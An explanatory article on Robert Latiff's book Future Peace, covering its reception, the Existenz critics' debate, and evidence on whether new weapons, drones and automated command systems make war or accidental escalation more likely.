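# Robert Latiff's Future Peace: Technology, Aggression, and the Rush to War

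## Who wrote Future Peace, and how was it received?

*Future Peace: Technology, Aggression, and the Rush to War* is a short book by Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general who teaches the ethics of weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame. It is about the decision to go to war. Latiff thinks Americans and their leaders put too much faith in advanced weapons, which makes them more willing to fight. He also fears that armed forces that hand more and more of their work to networks and artificial intelligence (AI) could turn a crisis into a war before anyone has time to think. The University of Notre Dame Press published the book on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

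Latiff came to the subject as an engineer. He has a physics degree (1971) and a master's (1973) and doctorate (1974) in materials science, all from Notre Dame, according to Notre Dame Press's announcement, *The Fight for More Ethical Technology in "Future Peace"*. He served for 32 years, first as an Army infantry officer, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War*, and then in the Air Force, from which he retired in 2006. Some of his military posts bear directly on the book. According to a biography printed by the Dakota Digital Academy, he commanded the Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center, the bunker in Colorado where the United States and Canada watched for missile and air attack. He also held senior technology and engineering posts at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites. Since retiring, he has worked in the field he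 criticises, advising intelligence agencies and companies on data mining and analytics.

### From *Future War* to *Future Peace*

In 2010 Latiff began teaching an undergraduate philosophy course at Notre Dame called "The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies". It covered drones, lasers, the enhancement of soldiers by drugs or other means, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, an account of how his books came about, Latiff (2022) calls the first, *Future War: Preparing for the New Global Battlefield*, a by-product of that course. He wrote *Future War* in 2015 and 2016 and published it in 2017.

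Both the course and *Future War* applied just war theory, a body of moral thought about when and how people may wage war, to new weapons. One main part of the theory, *jus in bello*, covers how a war may be fought, including whether soldiers spare civilians and whether the harm they do is in proportion to what they gain. The other, *jus ad bellum*, covers when going to war is justified. Latiff writes that *Future War* was more about *jus in bello* and that *Future Peace* is mostly about *jus ad bellum*. A University of Notre Dame news story from the spring of 2022 gives the same reason for the sequel, reporting that the first book had left him with unanswered questions about the justification of war.

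*Future Peace* overlaps with Latiff's earlier book, *Future War*. Sean Thompson, an Air Force captain who reviewed *Future War* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, reports that Latiff was already worried in 2017 that leaders who could send machines in place of soldiers would be more willing to fight. Thompson admired Latiff's grasp of the technologies and was surprised to find such an informed discussion of just war theory. He liked the last two chapters much less. In them, Latiff blames politicians, the media and the military for the public's ignorance of war, and Thompson thought they "border on diatribe". That ignorance is also one of the main themes of *Future Peace*.

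Latiff wrote *Future Peace* between 2018 and 2020, while in residence at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. By his account, two things had changed since his first book, *Future War*: a more belligerent administration had taken office in Washington, and interest in large datasets and AI had grown very fast. He therefore covered a narrower range of technologies than in *Future War*, which ran from gene editing to hypersonic missiles. *Future Peace* concentrates on AI in command and control and in decision-support systems. Command and control is the people, networks and procedures through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. Decision-support systems are software that analyses information and recommends actions, such as which targets to strike, while a human gives the order. The book's working subtitle, "Resisting War in a Hyper-Connected World", reflected this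 interest in networks. It appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Future Peace* (2020), a notice of a talk he gave during the residency. The published subtitle is "Technology, Aggression, and the Rush to War".

### Plan, thesis and disclaimers

The main text is 178 pages long, according to East Carolina University's library record for *Future Peace*, and has four chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. "A Giant Armed Nervous System" describes the networked American military. "Urges to Violence" covers the pressures that incline leaders and publics toward war, including the arms industry, nationalism and a fascination with superweapons. "Stumbling into War" discusses the danger of entering a conflict without properly choosing to, and "Avoiding War" proposes remedies.

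Latiff argues that the United States has long relied on better technology to win its wars, and that most of its citizens and politicians admire the weapons without understanding them. They come to think that force can settle any conflict, and they underestimate how hard the next war will be. Meanwhile, he says, American forces are stretched thin around the world, relations with China and Russia are getting worse, and the military is handing more of its judgements to software that even its users cannot fully understand. He warns that leaders may therefore choose war too lightly, or that an error or a hasty reading of a machine's output may start a war nobody chose. Latiff writes in the preface that the new technologies that "so enthrall us may actually increase the chances of war". Ahmed Khan quotes the preface at length in *Robert H. Latiff*, his March 2026 review for the newspaper Pakistan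 Link.

In the same preface, Latiff says that he is not "totally antiwar" and that trying to stop all wars would be unrealistic. He wants to prevent unnecessary wars and end the rest as soon and as humanely as possible. He also warns that he raises many questions for which he has "insufficient, unsatisfying, or no answers", some of them perhaps intractable, and that some of his recommendations amplify well-known ideas. He still thinks the questions are worth putting to the public. Reviewers later made some of the same criticisms of the book.

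### Prizes and reviews

The book did well with general reviewers. It won a bronze medal for science and technology, in adult nonfiction, at the 2022 INDIES, an award for self-published books and those from independent and university presses (Foreword Reviews, *Future Peace*). *Choice*, the magazine academic librarians use to decide what to buy, recommended it to everyone interested in national and international security, "from citizen scholars to politicians to specialists", in an extract reprinted by the Reilly Center, Latiff's base at Notre Dame. The *Choice* reviewer singled out his suggestion that militaries are building machines whose behaviour they may be unable to predict in the confusion of a modern war. Jonathan Alexander's review, also titled *Future Peace*, appeared in the *Naval War College Review*, a professional journal of the US Navy, in 2024. A line from it, quoted among the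 publisher's blurbs on the bookseller Woodslane's page for the book, calls the book "a prophetic work" and urges government, industry and concerned citizens to act on it.

Extracts of this kind are selected by people who want to sell the book, so they are good evidence that a reviewer liked it but not of what else the reviewer thought. Endorsements are weaker evidence still, because a press solicits them. The same page carries endorsements from three well-known people: William Perry, US secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997; Andrew Bacevich, a critic of America's recent wars; and Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame. Perry writes that public belief in new weapons "inevitably" makes war more likely, whereas Latiff, in his reply to critics, says only that such belief contributes to leaders' decisions, and grants that even this is hard to prove.

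Khan's is the most useful of the general reviews because he covers the book's faults as well as its merits. He praises its moral clarity, above all Latiff's insistence that the main danger, even without malice, lies in systems built to act faster than people can think. But he says that much of the criticism of the arms industry and public apathy will be familiar to anyone who knows the Cold War debates on nuclear ethics, and that the prescriptions are thin. Latiff calls for diplomacy, civic education and international cooperation, though he offers few concrete ways for states to slow an arms race. Khan concludes that the book is "more persuasive as a warning than as a roadmap".

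A paperback may soon widen the readership. The distributor Ingram Academic lists it for publication on 15 December 2026 at $22, and Barnes & Noble gives the same date. Both listings probably draw on the same data, so the date is best treated as provisional until the press confirms it.

### The critics in *Existenz*

By far the fullest discussion of the book is an exchange in *Existenz*, a journal of philosophy, religion, politics and the arts. It grew out of an "author meets critics" session, at which four scholars commented on the book and Latiff responded. The issue is dated spring 2022, but the essays first appeared in February 2024, so some of them discuss Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel.

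Two of the four critics work in American military education. In *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace* (2022), Patrick Bratton of the US Army War College reads the book as a warning about escalation that no leader intends. George Lucas of the US Naval Academy is the most sceptical. In *From Future War to Future Peace* (2022), he treats Latiff's two books as a single project, in which the first has to supply the evidence for the second's conclusions, and finds too little evidence there to show that new technology makes war more frequent. The other two critics work at civilian institutions. Gregory Reichberg of the Peace Research Institute Oslo is mainly concerned with distinguishing between kinds of military AI in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *Cheap War and What It Will Do* (2022), Ryan Jenkins of California Polytechnic State University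 proposes analysing the whole problem in terms of what war costs and who bears those costs.

All four praise the book, some warmly. Bratton, who has been reading books about the future of war since the 1990s, says most of them stretch one idea, good enough for a magazine article, to the length of a book. His main complaint about Latiff's book is that it has many ideas but doesn't connect them. Latiff's causes of violence include the fascination with technology, the arms industry, nationalism, militarism, the media, climate change, competition for resources and bad schooling. Bratton thinks he describes each of them well, but cannot see how they are linked or whether some matter more than others.

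Latiff replies to this objection, though he attributes it to Jenkins. "Obviously, I feel they are all important," he writes, or he would not have mentioned them. He then ranks a few of them by how long they would take to fix. Arms control needs only political will, he says, while improving poor education or bringing back conscription would likely take generations. This doesn't answer the objection, because it ranks remedies and Bratton had asked about causes. Anyone who wants to act on the book needs to know which causes matter most. If nationalism does most of the harm and the arms industry rather little, a country could completely reform its arms industry and be hardly any safer. Scholars of war have no agreed ranking that Latiff could have used, though, and a survey for general readers can do some good without one.

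The other critics saw the book's construction differently from Bratton. Reichberg found the treatment cohesive and lucid. Jenkins found, if anything, too many connections: "Everything refers to and relies upon everything else." The three verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Bratton wanted an account of which factors drive which, and a book can be full of cross-references without giving one.

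Jenkins writes that the density also risks "nurturing a helpless pessimism", because the problems seem so great and pressing while the solutions seem distant or unrealistic, and readers are left with few easy answers about what to do. He does not think the effect is total, and he ends by describing the book as "a call to action". Khan also finds the tone more urgent and pessimistic than that of *Future War*.

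Latiff never directly answers the charge of pessimism, but he is not a fatalist. He writes in the preface that peace is possible if nearly everyone concerned works intensively for it, and he ends the book with the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's remark that nothing in history is inevitable. Elsewhere in his reply, however, he concedes much of what Jenkins says about the remedies. He considers conscription, the most drastic of them, highly unlikely in the United States unless someone attacks the country directly. Though his diagnosis is alarming, he asks only for a public discussion of the idea.

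The last general criticism is that the book is too American. Khan calls its perspective "heavily US-centric", and Reichberg, writing as a European, considers the fascination with superweapons distinctively American. He remarks that even Japan, which has embraced robots, shows no such affection for weapons. Bratton presses the point hardest, asking whether Latiff describes a danger for all states or a problem of the United States. Other countries also decide whether a war happens, and several of them are building the same systems. Would it be enough for Washington to improve its schools and media, loosen its ties with the arms industry and limit its military AI if its rivals did none of this? Bratton particularly wants to know whether Russia and China are optimistic or pessimistic about how a future war would go.

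Latiff concedes that it would be unrealistic to think American action alone could make the world peaceful, but he gives a respectable reason for an American general to address Americans first. He argues that the United States remains a key player, perhaps the key one, and that others often follow its lead. He adds that American aggressiveness and spending on new weapons too often prompt other countries to do the same.

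His answer about Russia and China is weaker. He says Russia has shown itself willing to use any form of conflict and any weapon without regard to morality, while China is arming very quickly but behaves with somewhat more restraint. Bratton had asked what the two governments expect, but this describes what they do. The difference is central to Latiff's thesis that leaders who trust their weapons too much go to war too easily. To show that this is true outside the United States, he would need evidence of what Russian or Chinese leaders think their weapons can achieve. He offers a little elsewhere in the reply, where he recalls that Vladimir Putin boasted of new missiles in the months before he invaded Ukraine and suggests that Putin may have believed what he said.

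## Why does Latiff think new weapons tempt leaders into war?

Latiff most fears a war that starts by accident, but he also argues that leaders choose war more often than they would if they and the voters saw its full burden. One reason is misplaced faith in weapons that few people understand. Another is that Americans feel little of the burden of their wars, because the United States has had an all-volunteer military since 1973 and fights far from home and on borrowed money.

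### The urges to violence

Latiff's *Book excerpt* (2022), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is part of the chapter on the urges to violence. He writes that many of these pressures are old, but new technology strengthens them because decisions have to be made faster, weapons reach further, attackers can stay anonymous, and some weapons are now cheap enough for newcomers to buy.

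The historians Perry Miller and David Nye wrote of a "technological sublime", an almost religious awe that Americans felt before new machines. Latiff thinks Americans came to feel it about weapons too. His best example comes from 1986, when he worked in the Pentagon office of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles. He and his colleagues spent days on a few words for the president's State of the Union address, announcing a hypersonic aircraft that would carry passengers around the world and might also serve as a weapon. The advertised schedule was three years, but Ben Rich, a celebrated Lockheed engineer, doubted anyone could build it in fifty.

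Latiff worries that leaders who boast like this to deter an enemy come to believe their own claims. The story is good evidence that governments oversell weapons, but not that overselling leads to war, since boasting about a nonexistent aircraft did not lead Reagan to attack anyone.

Latiff explains the lack of understanding by retelling "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He concludes that people can command a power without mastering it. His own career partly supports this. As a young officer in the mid-1970s, he ran a US Army nuclear weapons depot in Europe, felt proud of the responsibility and rationalised his dread. Three decades later, after he had studied the engineering of modern warheads and stood among rows of them, he found the dread far harder to rationalise. But he also writes that the scientists who built the first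 bombs, and who understood them better than anyone, fell for the "elegance" of the physics. Knowing how a weapon works evidently does not protect a person from its appeal, which complicates Latiff's hope that a better-informed public would be slower to fight.

The arms industry matters to Latiff's argument because it keeps supplying weapons and constantly warns that enemies are catching up. He reports that in 2018 it employed over 700 lobbyists and spent $126 million on lobbying. He also cites historical data from the political scientist Jonathan Caverley, in which a rise of one standard deviation in average defence spending was associated with a fourfold rise in the risk of military aggression. But governments that mean to fight buy weapons first, so the intention may explain some of the spending. Caverley's figure also measures spending, while Latiff's thesis is about what people believe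 their weapons can do.

His evidence on education is weaker. In *Existenz*, Latiff cites the sociologist Seymour Lipset, who drew on studies from 1948 to 1958 that linked low education to intolerance, racism, extreme nationalism and xenophobia. To connect these attitudes to war, Latiff would have to show that intolerant voters want wars and that leaders act on their wishes, but the findings he cites don't address either point.

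Latiff uses three historical cases. One is a 1964 interview in which J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was asked whether anyone had seriously discussed not using it. He replied that "the decision was implicit in the project". Latiff takes this to mean that leaders who invest in superweapons already intend to use them. But the United States had been at war for more than three years when it dropped the bomb, so Oppenheimer's remark about how it fought that war doesn't show that new weapons tempt leaders to start one.

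The 2003 Iraq war fits Latiff's argument better. He says Iraq posed no credible threat to the United States, yet politicians stirred up enthusiasm for war in a public that had paid little attention and would not have to fight. But his account is about public apathy and hardly mentions weapons.

The remaining example is Vladimir Putin, who, by Latiff's account, boasted before invading Ukraine of missiles that would make Russia unstoppable. Putin had also said in 2017, more than four years before the invasion, that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Latiff says only that if Putin believed all this, it may have influenced him. That is possible, but Putin may equally have counted on a feeble Ukrainian defence, which would have made the war look easy even without new missiles.

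### Cheap war

Jenkins restates the argument using an idea from Eugene Volokh's 1995 paper "Cheap Speech and What It Will Do", which forecast that the internet would strengthen extremists by making it cheap to reach an audience. Jenkins argues that leaders will likewise want more war when most people feel less of its burden. America's recent wars have still cost trillions of dollars, but the government borrows the money and leaves the debt to be repaid later, and the deaths and injuries fall on a volunteer force of about one per cent of society. Everyone else grows blasé, so politicians risk little by threatening war.

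Offence–defence theory, which political scientists associate mainly with Robert Jervis, leads to a similar conclusion. According to the theory, war is more likely when people think attacking is easier than defending. A state that expects a quick victory has reason to strike, and neighbours who doubt they could hold out have reason to strike first. Bratton applies the theory to Latiff's book and quotes another of its proponents, Stephen Van Evera, who observed that leaders who choose war have often underestimated its toll. Latiff knew this literature, as the introduction to the University of Notre Dame Press edition cites a 1995 article by Sean Lynn-Jones on the theory and its critics.

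An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a leader sees a 0.6 chance of a gain worth 100, so that an attack is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 before losses. If she expects the war to bring losses of 70, she would end up 10 worse off on average, so she doesn't attack. Then, because of new weapons, she comes to expect losses of only 50. She now expects to end up 10 better off, so she attacks. The actual losses are 90, which means a decision like hers leaves a leader 30 worse off on average. She ends up 10 better off if she wins and 90 worse off if she fails.

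In Latiff's version, the leader expected the war to cost 50 rather than 90 because she was fascinated with weapons. In Jenkins's version, she may know that it will cost 90 and attack anyway, because 40 of that will fall on soldiers, their families and future taxpayers. Better information would stop the leader who underestimated the cost, but it wouldn't stop one who knew that others would bear much of it.

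Faith in weapons can also make a leader more willing to fight by raising her estimate of her chance of success. If the leader still expects losses of 70 but thinks her weapons raise that chance to 0.8, she again expects to gain 10. Often, though, technology won't change the decision. A leader who expected losses of 100 and now expects 80 still won't go to war.

Latiff endorses the cheap-war argument in his reply to the critics. He adds that a war can eventually become a greater burden than the aggressor will bear, as Vietnam did for the United States and Afghanistan for the Soviet Union. However, the prospect of that burden prevented neither war, though the burden helped end them years later.

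Reichberg suggests that new weapons could also lead to deliberate war in a way Latiff does not expressly mention. A government that fears its rival will soon gain a decisive advantage, perhaps from military AI, may attack before that happens, even if it does not overrate its own weapons.

### Lucas's objection

Lucas accepts that new weapons are spreading fast and that the American public neglects its military. But he rejects Latiff's conclusion that this leads to more wars, calling it conjecture and "barely a plausible induction" from the evidence. He argues that wars have political or economic causes, and that their frequency depends on how often adversaries fail to reach a settlement, grow frustrated or desperate, and resort to force. In his view, technology changes how destructive wars are, how many civilians die and, often, who wins, but not how often wars happen. For example, he says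 the telescope helped the Venetian navy defeat the Ottomans but did not make naval wars more common. He also says that no war has happened because someone had built drones or precision-guided bombs.

Lucas also gives counterexamples. People often credit the prospect of mutual destruction with preventing a third world war, although Lucas grants that conflict moved into proxy wars, insurgencies and terrorism instead. American planners, frustrated by bombs too terrible to use, then ordered smaller, tactical nuclear weapons, and nobody has used those either. From the 1970s, designers worked on making weapons more precise. These weapons killed far fewer bystanders, and in 1991 they helped end a war that had begun for a political reason, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

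Lucas is right that Latiff has not proved his case, but Lucas's own claim about causes is too strong. A territorial dispute can explain why two governments are hostile without explaining why one of them attacks this year, which depends partly on the losses it expects from attacking. In Lucas's nuclear example, fear of unbearable losses prevented a world war. If that is right, technology does affect how often wars happen, and weapons that make the expected losses look small could make war more frequent. Lucas nearly grants this. He says the frequency of war depends on how hard adversaries try diplomacy, and he describes how technology and the all-volunteer force together shield Americans from the consequences of their leaders' policies, so that a show of force seems simpler than diplomacy.

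Latiff sets nuclear weapons aside as a special case, and so gives up some of the best evidence that the prospect of heavy losses restrains leaders. His answer on precision weapons is stronger. He says they limit the harm done in a war without obviously preventing one, and that their accuracy may encourage armies to use them more, though he leaves that question open.

In his main reply, Latiff concedes that wars have political causes. He is not sure he ever explicitly said that technology causes more of them, but if he did, he "sent the wrong message". He believes that an unquestioning faith in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight.

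Latiff's reply to Lucas makes a narrower claim than his book does. In the preface he warns that new technologies "may actually increase the chances of war", and on page 3, which Jenkins quotes, he writes that they "make war easier". The word "may" is cautious, and technology could have this effect through leaders' faith in weapons. But he went further when the book came out. Notre Dame News' *New book addresses dangers of technological warfare* (2022) quotes him as saying that stocks of arms and high-tech weapons "embolden autocrats and invite their own use". Even in the reply he maintains that war is more likely when it is cheaper, which can be true whether or not anyone overrates a weapon. He seems to think that both the weapons themselves and leaders' faith in them make war more likely, though Lucas's objection drew out only the second, more modest view.

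### Who expects an easy war?

The modest view still requires leaders who think war will be easy. Bratton, who has taught in professional military education for twenty years, says officers rarely predict that future conflicts will be easy, however proud American leaders are of their forces. According to offence–defence theory, that should make war less likely. Latiff could answer that civilians make the decision to go to war, and that his complaint is about their ignorance.

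Bratton recalls that this worry was common in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when enthusiasts for a "revolution in military affairs" promised that sensors, stealth and long-range precision weapons would transform war. Critics feared that policymakers would use force more often if they thought it was easy and carried almost no risk. The argument faded as attention moved to terrorism and irregular warfare.

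Stephanie Carvin, whose 2022 article Reichberg summarises, also traces the pursuit of risk-free war to this period and to American hubris after the 1991 Gulf War. She considers it a predominantly American approach. Reichberg infers that the same weapons might not lower the threshold for war if, say, a Dutch, Japanese or Indian force had them. This inference fits Latiff's reply to Lucas, because it attributes the danger to people's beliefs about weapons. But if Latiff accepted it, his theory would be about American wars and would do little to explain Putin's.

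### Evidence from drones

Researchers can use drones to test whether lower risk makes leaders more willing to use force, because drones put no pilot in danger. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019), in his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, described an imaginary crisis to 78 military officers at two US Air Force colleges. A hostile state had begun to develop chemical weapons, and the United States planned to destroy the weapons plant. He randomly assigned each officer a version in which the mission would use special operations troops, a crewed bomber or drones. Everything else stayed the same, including a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the force and a "moderate" likelihood of success. He gave the same scenario to 303 members of the public. In a separate survey, he asked 1,609 others whether they approved of the mission, and also varied its chance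 of success.

| Lin-Greenberg's respondents | Ground troops | Crewed bomber | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 officers: would launch | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| 303 civilians: would launch | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| 1,609 civilians: approve, success likely | 53% | 61% | 77% |
| 1,609 civilians: approve, success unlikely | 16% | 20% | 40% |

The groups of officers were small, about 26 each, but the gap between 8 and 63 per cent is very large. A third of those in the drone group explained their answer by the low risk to American forces. Lower risk made these officers more willing to use force even though they know weapons well, which counts against Latiff's premise that ignorance is the problem. They understood correctly that a drone has no crew to lose, and some doubted that it could destroy the plant. Their reluctance to send troops also fits Bratton's remark about officers.

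The type of force made no significant difference among the 303 civilians. It did in the larger survey, but the chance of success mattered more. More people approved of a ground raid that would probably work than of a drone raid that would probably fail. Latiff could still be right, since people who overrate a weapon will also overrate its chance of success. Lin-Greenberg could not detect this because he told his respondents the odds.

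Drones may have a calming effect once fighting has started. Nathan Leys, whom Reichberg quotes, argued in 2018 that a government would feel less pressure to retaliate for lost machines, because destroyed autonomous weapons "do not have grieving families". Leaders looking for a way out of a crisis could also blame a malfunction.

Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the point about retaliation in *Wargame of Drones*. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and asked each to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and none proposed strikes in retaliation. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. The other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard, and all three proposed strikes. Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the kind of aircraft had made no difference,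 chance would have produced this split only once in 35 times.

A survey of 158 officers had a similar result, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived. Two real incidents also fit this pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

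The games had no opposing team, however, so they could not show how attacks and counterattacks might escalate. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses might provoke a stronger response and an enemy who expects no retaliation may shoot down more drones.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) joins the two findings, arguing that drones encourage leaders to use force but that the resulting clashes are less likely to grow into wider and more intense conflicts. He told MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that countries are widening "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". In a February 2026 talk, he called the two effects "moral hazard" and "escalation control", according to Vercesi's (2026) report, also titled *The Remote Revolution*.

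This only partly supports Latiff's thesis. Cheap weapons do seem to make leaders more willing to order a raid or a reconnaissance flight, but his thesis is about war, and the wargames suggest that incidents involving drones are less likely to lead to one. In a critical note on Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University points to a concession that helps Latiff more, which is that drones shrink the range of peaceful settlements open to rivals. The reasoning is that rivals will accept fewer compromises to avoid fighting when they expect smaller losses from it.

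Alnajar's main complaint is that Lin-Greenberg never says whether more frequent but less escalatory clashes would mean more or less violence overall. The same question arises with autonomous weapons. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue, but do not test, that these weapons make leaders more willing to go to war by reducing the losses they expect. They warn that an increase in the number of conflicts can outweigh a fall in the casualties of each. If each clash killed half as many people but there were three times as many clashes, deaths would rise by half.

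## How could fast, automated systems start a war that nobody chose?

Latiff mainly fears accidental escalation, in which an error, a malfunction or haste pushes a conflict across a threshold that a participant considers significant, although no leader chose to cross it. Even Lucas largely agrees on this point. He writes that the instability Latiff describes poses "a clear and present danger", and growing reliance on AI adds to the risk of accidents and misperceptions.

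### A "giant armed nervous system"

American forces connect satellites, radars, ships, aircraft and command posts so that a sensor in one place can direct a weapon in another. Latiff calls the result a "giant armed nervous system" (p. 9, quoted in Bratton). It collects far more data than any staff could read, so software sifts the warnings, passes on those that look important and recommends responses.

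Automation speeds up military action on both sides, leaving each less time to decide how to respond. A commander who might lose his missiles within minutes wants to decide within minutes, which is too soon to telephone the other government or wait a day for more information. On page 13 Latiff warns that such fast decisions may "crowd out the opportunity for diplomatic efforts or negotiations". On page 35 he describes "a sort of unstable equilibrium", in which an unexpected event could cause a failure and then a conflict.

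In a hypothetical case, two countries are in a stand-off at sea, and one loses contact with a satellite that has broken down. That country's software ranks an enemy strike as the most likely cause and recommends sending the bombers into the air, where a missile attack can't destroy them. The general on duty agrees, since this only protects the bombers. The other country's software detects them and ranks an attack as the most likely explanation, and its general has eight minutes to respond. Both generals have acted defensibly given what they knew, and neither government wanted a war.

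Some writers on future war expect sensors and AI to flood commanders with information, while others expect jamming, cyberattacks and swarms of drones to cut them off from their own troops. Bratton reads Latiff as leaning towards the second view. Either situation is dangerous, because a commander flooded with information depends on whatever the software selects, and one who has lost contact can't call back a unit that has misread the situation.

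### Why a human order may not be enough

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Reichberg points out that people can give every final order and still cause a disaster if they are in a great hurry and rely on information from a machine. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, and the way a system presents the options can sway their choice.

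Even an excellent warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a real missile attack comes on one day in 100,000, and the system always detects it but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. False alarms are then ten times as common as attacks, so when an alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Suppose a separate radar confirms every real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a hundred. If the radar also reports missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 per cent. But if the radar display uses data from the same faulty satellite without the officer knowing, its report adds nothing, because it will repeat the satellite's errors. A fast, closely connected network can deprive the officer of both the time and the independent source needed to check a warning.

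### The false alarm of 1983

The book gives the example of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov (whom Lucas calls Demitri), a Soviet officer who made good use of the few minutes he had. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

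Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He could not launch anything himself, but if he had confirmed the warning, they would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back. He reported a malfunction, and investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar showed nothing. His pause helped because he used it to compare the satellite computer's report with what he knew from other sources. That would have been harder if software had already merged everything into a single score.

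Nobody can be sure that Petrov prevented a war, because his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles. He admitted that he had been far from certain himself.

### Normal accidents

Bratton thinks the book should have used an existing theory of such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons, using declassified documents to show how accidents during Cold War crises could have led to nuclear escalation.

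These systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot recognise. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can stop to work out what has gone wrong. People in universities, which Perrow classed as complex but loosely coupled, usually have time to deal with a mistake. Dams are tightly coupled but simple, so the operators can at least see what is happening.

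Latiff's nervous system has both properties. In the invented case, a broken satellite, a bomber force and a rival's software interact in a way that neither country could have tested, because neither has the other's software. No one then has time to find the fault. Sagan also warns of common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, as when a radar display and a satellite display use the same bad data.

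In his reply, Latiff agrees that Sagan's work is relevant and says he did not know this book. But he discusses only what Sagan says about the spread of nuclear weapons and leaves out the theory of accidents, which would have helped him more.

The theory has its own weakness because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have about a 67 per cent chance of getting through forty years without one (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would be about 96 per cent. The peaceful end of the Cold War is therefore little help in judging which annual figure is nearer the truth. Sagan's near misses are more informative, but we can't derive a figure from them either.

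But Bratton also quotes a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which calls it almost axiomatic that weapons do not escalate and that "people escalate with weapons". This is partly right, because a misfire widens a conflict only if someone on the other side treats it as an attack, and governments sometimes let such incidents pass, as Russia did when Turkey shot down its drone in 2015. But this depends on people knowing what has happened and having time to choose. Latiff can accept that people escalate and still worry that they will do so because a machine misread the situation. He also fears weapons that use force without a human decision.

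### Why governments may not slow down

The security dilemma helps explain why governments may not agree to slow down, despite the dangers of speed. When one state arms to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and arms as well, and both may end up in more danger. Reichberg cites Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic, who argue that AI-enabled weapons may intensify the dilemma because operating "at machine speed" seems to offer a decisive advantage. Whether or not the advantage is real, a government that believes in it will hesitate to keep a slow human in the process while its rival removes one.

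Reichberg adds that fear of falling behind could lead states to put weapons into service before testing them properly. The head of a Norwegian defence company told him that testing an advanced military system can take more than eight years. A government that thinks it is losing a race will be tempted to skip some of this testing, and weapons may then fire by accident when nobody has time to explain what happened. Reichberg thinks this supports Latiff's warnings about high-speed warfare, though he gives no example of it happening.

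### Which kinds of AI?

Reichberg objects, however, that Latiff treats all military AI alike. The Aegis Combat System, which American warships use to defend themselves against missiles, relies on knowledge experts have written into it. Engineers understand this kind of AI well, and years of testing have improved both the system and the crews' training. In machine learning, by contrast, engineers show a program many examples and it adjusts itself until its answers fit them. Even its designers may be unable to trace how it reached a particular answer. Reichberg thinks most of Latiff's fears apply only to this newer kind of AI.

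Latiff calls this "a valid comment". He says he worries less about AI in predictable fields such as logistics, where the data are orderly, than about systems trained on sparse, biased or disorderly data. His example of such systems is the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sharpen the distinction by sorting military systems by what they do. Decision-support systems process intelligence or nominate targets. Autonomous weapons range from missiles that select a ship within limits their operators set to aircraft that could plan whole missions. Other systems schedule repairs, manage supplies or do office work.

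Latiff's accidental war requires a system that can warn leaders that they are under attack, suggest a response, or fire without them. How engineers built the system is a separate matter. Some military decision-support systems in the 1970s followed hand-written decision trees, and many newer ones learn from data. Software that predicts when a tank's engine will fail is much less of a worry, even if it uses machine learning.

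Wood and colleagues also think that decision-support systems may tempt people to hand over their judgement more than autonomous weapons do, which supports Latiff's choice to concentrate on decision support. But the boundary between the two can shift during a battle. For example, Ukrainian firms make modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut it off from its operator.

Hand-written rules don't guarantee safety either. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were exchanging fire with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. The system was well understood, and a human gave the order to fire. Haste seems to have caused the mistake, so Reichberg's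 distinction is less reassuring than it first appears.

### Language models in simulated crises

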